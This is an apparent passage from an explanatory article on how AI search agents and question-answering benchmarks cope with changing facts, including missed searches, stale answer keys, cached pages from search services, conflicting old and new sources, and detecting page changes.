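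To find out why the models failed, the researchers gave all eight the same search tool and recorded every query. They also told each model the date, its knowledge cutoff, and to search if a fact might have changed. Even so, most failures on deaths happened because the model ran no search that could have revealed the death. This caused at least 75% of these failures in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort setting.

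More effort helped mainly because the models searched more. On questions about deaths, the share they failed because they hadn't run a relevant search fell by 28.9 percentage points on average, and their accuracy rose by 28.1.

Some models searched and still gave outdated answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the words "alive 2025" in a search to check whether Ed Iskenderian, a hot-rod engine pioneer, was still living. It found five pages about his birthdays, all from before his death in February 2026, and told the user it had verified his status. Putting 2025 in the query may have led it to old pages. Qwen3.7-Max found a Wikipedia passage stating that Viktor Orbán had stopped being Hungary's prime minister in 2026, but still presented him as the current one.

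These failure rates would be much lower for ordinary requests, because Phukan and colleagues chose only cases where a recent event had ruled out one of the model's usual suggestions. But the gap matters for most of the question sets discussed so far, whose questions are directly about the changed fact. The question "Who is the mayor of Paris?" identifies the fact to look up, but an agent that always answers it correctly might still invite the former mayor when someone asks for help planning a summit. Scores on sets such as FreshQA and LiveSearch therefore probably overstate how well agents keep up with changes that users don't mention.

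Indirect questions about deaths are also easier to maintain, because the judge needs only the names of people who must not be recommended, and that part of the answer key can't go out of date. But like other questions about recent events, they become less useful as newer models learn the answers in training.

### When the answer key is more likely to be wrong

The high scores on direct questions also affect how reviewers should treat a mismatch. Suppose that five of every 100 stored answers are stale and an agent finds the current answer to 97% of the questions. For every 100 questions, the agent will correctly disagree with about five stale answers and wrongly disagree with about three sound ones. The stored answer would then be wrong in more than 60% of the mismatches.

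If the agent finds only 70% of the current answers, it will wrongly disagree with about 28 correct stored answers and rightly disagree with three or four stale ones. The stored answer would be wrong in only about a tenth of the mismatches. The best OWL system on GAIA is closer to this case, since Hu and colleagues attributed about half of its errors to the underlying models or the tools.

As agents make fewer mistakes, a growing share of mismatches will come from errors in the answer key, unless its maintainers correct it. They could start by checking questions on which several strong agents agree with each other but not with the key. That agreement is weaker evidence against the key if the agents all read the same outdated version of a page, which can happen even when the live page is correct.

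### Old copies from the search service

When an agent opens a page, its search service may give it a stored copy instead of fetching the page again. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how old these copies can be. Between September and November 2026, they tested the services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to software developers.

For the main experiment, the researchers built their own websites and put random codes in the pages, so that a model could neither guess nor remember the codes. They asked a service for one code, changed the page, and later asked for another. The code in the reply showed which version of the page the service had used, and the website's log showed whether the service had fetched the page again.

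They couldn't use this method on other people's websites, so they also asked for numbers that only rise, such as the length of the Ethereum blockchain. They recorded eight of these numbers every five minutes and asked each service for them every 45 minutes for about three days. An answer that matched the number from two hours earlier was two hours old. For Anthropic, they used the fetch time the service reports.

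| Service | Time before answers reflected a change to a test page | Typical age of answers about rising numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not tested | Close to zero |
| OpenAI | About 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
| xAI | A day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | A day or more | About 11 hours |

The two columns are broadly compatible, because a copy that a service keeps for a day is about 12 hours old on average when someone asks for it. Some answers were much older. For example, Anthropic's service usually used a copy more than ten days old to answer questions about one number published by a US standards agency, even though the agency tells services not to store the page.

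For a question about a mayor, an 11-hour delay matters only just after a new mayor takes office. It matters much more for a benchmark like LiveSearch, where the correct answers change daily. An agent could look up the right share on the right page and still report the previous day's price. This would be scored the same as the mistakes agents make by misunderstanding "latest".

A fetch in the log doesn't prove that the agent read the new version. After Chen and colleagues updated a page, OpenAI's service fetched it again but answered from the old version in about 60% of the follow-up questions. The service may answer from its stored copy and fetch the page only to update that copy for the next question. Citations are no more reliable. On public pages, xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer but reported being unable to read it in 46% of them.

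Running the question again may not settle the disagreement, because the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages they had fetched for other customers, so two research groups could receive the same old copy. Chen and colleagues found that adding a random tag to the end of a page's web address made all three services fetch the page again. A reviewer can use this to see whether a fresh copy changes the answer, as long as the page hasn't changed again since the original run.

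### Why only one service could be tested on ordinary pages

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure the age of copies of 90 frequently updated homepages. They asked each service twice to quote the first 12 words after a fixed line on the page, once with the normal address and once with a random tag that forced a new fetch. If only the tagged request produced text matching their own download, they counted the normal answer as stale. An old copy couldn't explain a match from only the normal request, so they used those cases to estimate how often other errors occurred.

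Anthropic had 20 stale answers and 3 of the opposite kind, OpenAI had 10 and 9, Google had 17 and 13, and xAI had 12 and 4, so the differences for OpenAI, Google and xAI could be due to chance. Models often paraphrased a page or quoted the wrong part of it, and these answers looked much like answers from an old copy.

Only Anthropic's service reported when it had fetched each page and what text it had received, so Chen and colleagues could check the age of its copies directly. About 65% of its answers to the normal addresses came from copies more than an hour old, and 7% from copies more than a week old. They also found that comparing the quoted words had caught only half of the stale answers. For the other services, outsiders can't reliably tell from the reply alone whether a page was old or misread.

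These results may not last, because Anthropic's service changed how it handled some of the test pages midway through the study. Researchers can avoid depending on how the service handles pages by giving the agent a browsing tool they control.

### When old and current pages appear together

Even if the search service returns the current page, it may return outdated ones too. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model receives both. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then generated questions about them, each with a current and an outdated answer. One asks which basketball team Russell Westbrook plays for, and its answer changed from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets in the summer of 2024.

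Each model received a passage with the current answer and an irrelevant passage on a similar subject, then repeated the test with an outdated passage added. Every passage had a date, and the models were instructed to prefer the most recent information.

| Model | Correct without the outdated passage | Correct with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 66.9% |
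| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 54.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B still got 92.6% right with six irrelevant passages and no outdated one, so the amount of text wasn't the problem. The order of the passages did matter, but its effect varied by model. Llama 3.1 70B did better when the newest passage came first (88.4% versus 73.5%), while Qwen did better when it came last (63.9% versus 41.4%). The same model can therefore give different answers on two days if the search engine returns the same pages in a different order.

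These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The Orbán example shows that the problem hasn't disappeared, but for deaths in BlindToChange, such failures were much less common than failures to search.

Favouring recent pages in search results only partly solves the problem. When Ouyang and colleagues did this in their own search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with a document containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%.

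Sometimes sources disagree even though neither is out of date. Suppose the question is how many papers a researcher has published, and the researcher's homepage lists 48 while Google Scholar lists 61. The homepage may be old, or it may leave out drafts and conference abstracts that Google Scholar includes. A reviewer can look for copies of both pages from when the annotator wrote the question. If the numbers already differed then, time may not be the cause, and updating the stored answer won't settle which number is right. The question needs a named source or a definition of what counts as a paper.

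### When the page changes but the answer doesn't

Maintainers could try to find stale answers with a program that reports any changes to the source pages. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) provide evidence in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* that most of these reports would be false alarms. Their FreshCache-Bench contains 8,072 questions, some from FreshQA and SealQA, grouped by how quickly the answers are likely to change. For each question, they saved web pages and checked them again after one hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days.

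Pages changed often, even for questions about history or definitions. The researchers estimated that half of the pages for these "timeless" questions would change within 22 days. They then used a small language model to check 396 cases in which a page's main text had changed within a day, to see whether the change would make the earlier answer wrong.

| Type of question | Changed pages checked | Changes that would make the answer wrong |
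|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 | 1 (5%) |
| Slow, over weeks or months | 53 | 11 (21%) |
| Medium, within days | 104 | 21 (20%) |
| Fast, within hours | 126 | 42 (33%) |
| Real time, within minutes | 91 | 61 (67%) |
| All | 396 | 136 (34%) |

The other changes were things like new banners and view counts, or edits unrelated to the question. The single "timeless" answer that supposedly changed within a day may reflect a model error or a misclassified question. In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues generated answers from the old and new pages for 250 questions, and only 17.2% of the page changes led to a wrong answer. The true share of important changes could therefore be well below a third.

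A maintainer could avoid many false alarms by storing the sentence that supports each answer and checking only whether that sentence has changed. This check would miss a page that is itself out of date. If the West Bengal government did leave Banerjee on its website after she left office, a program checking only that page would have kept her name in the answer key.
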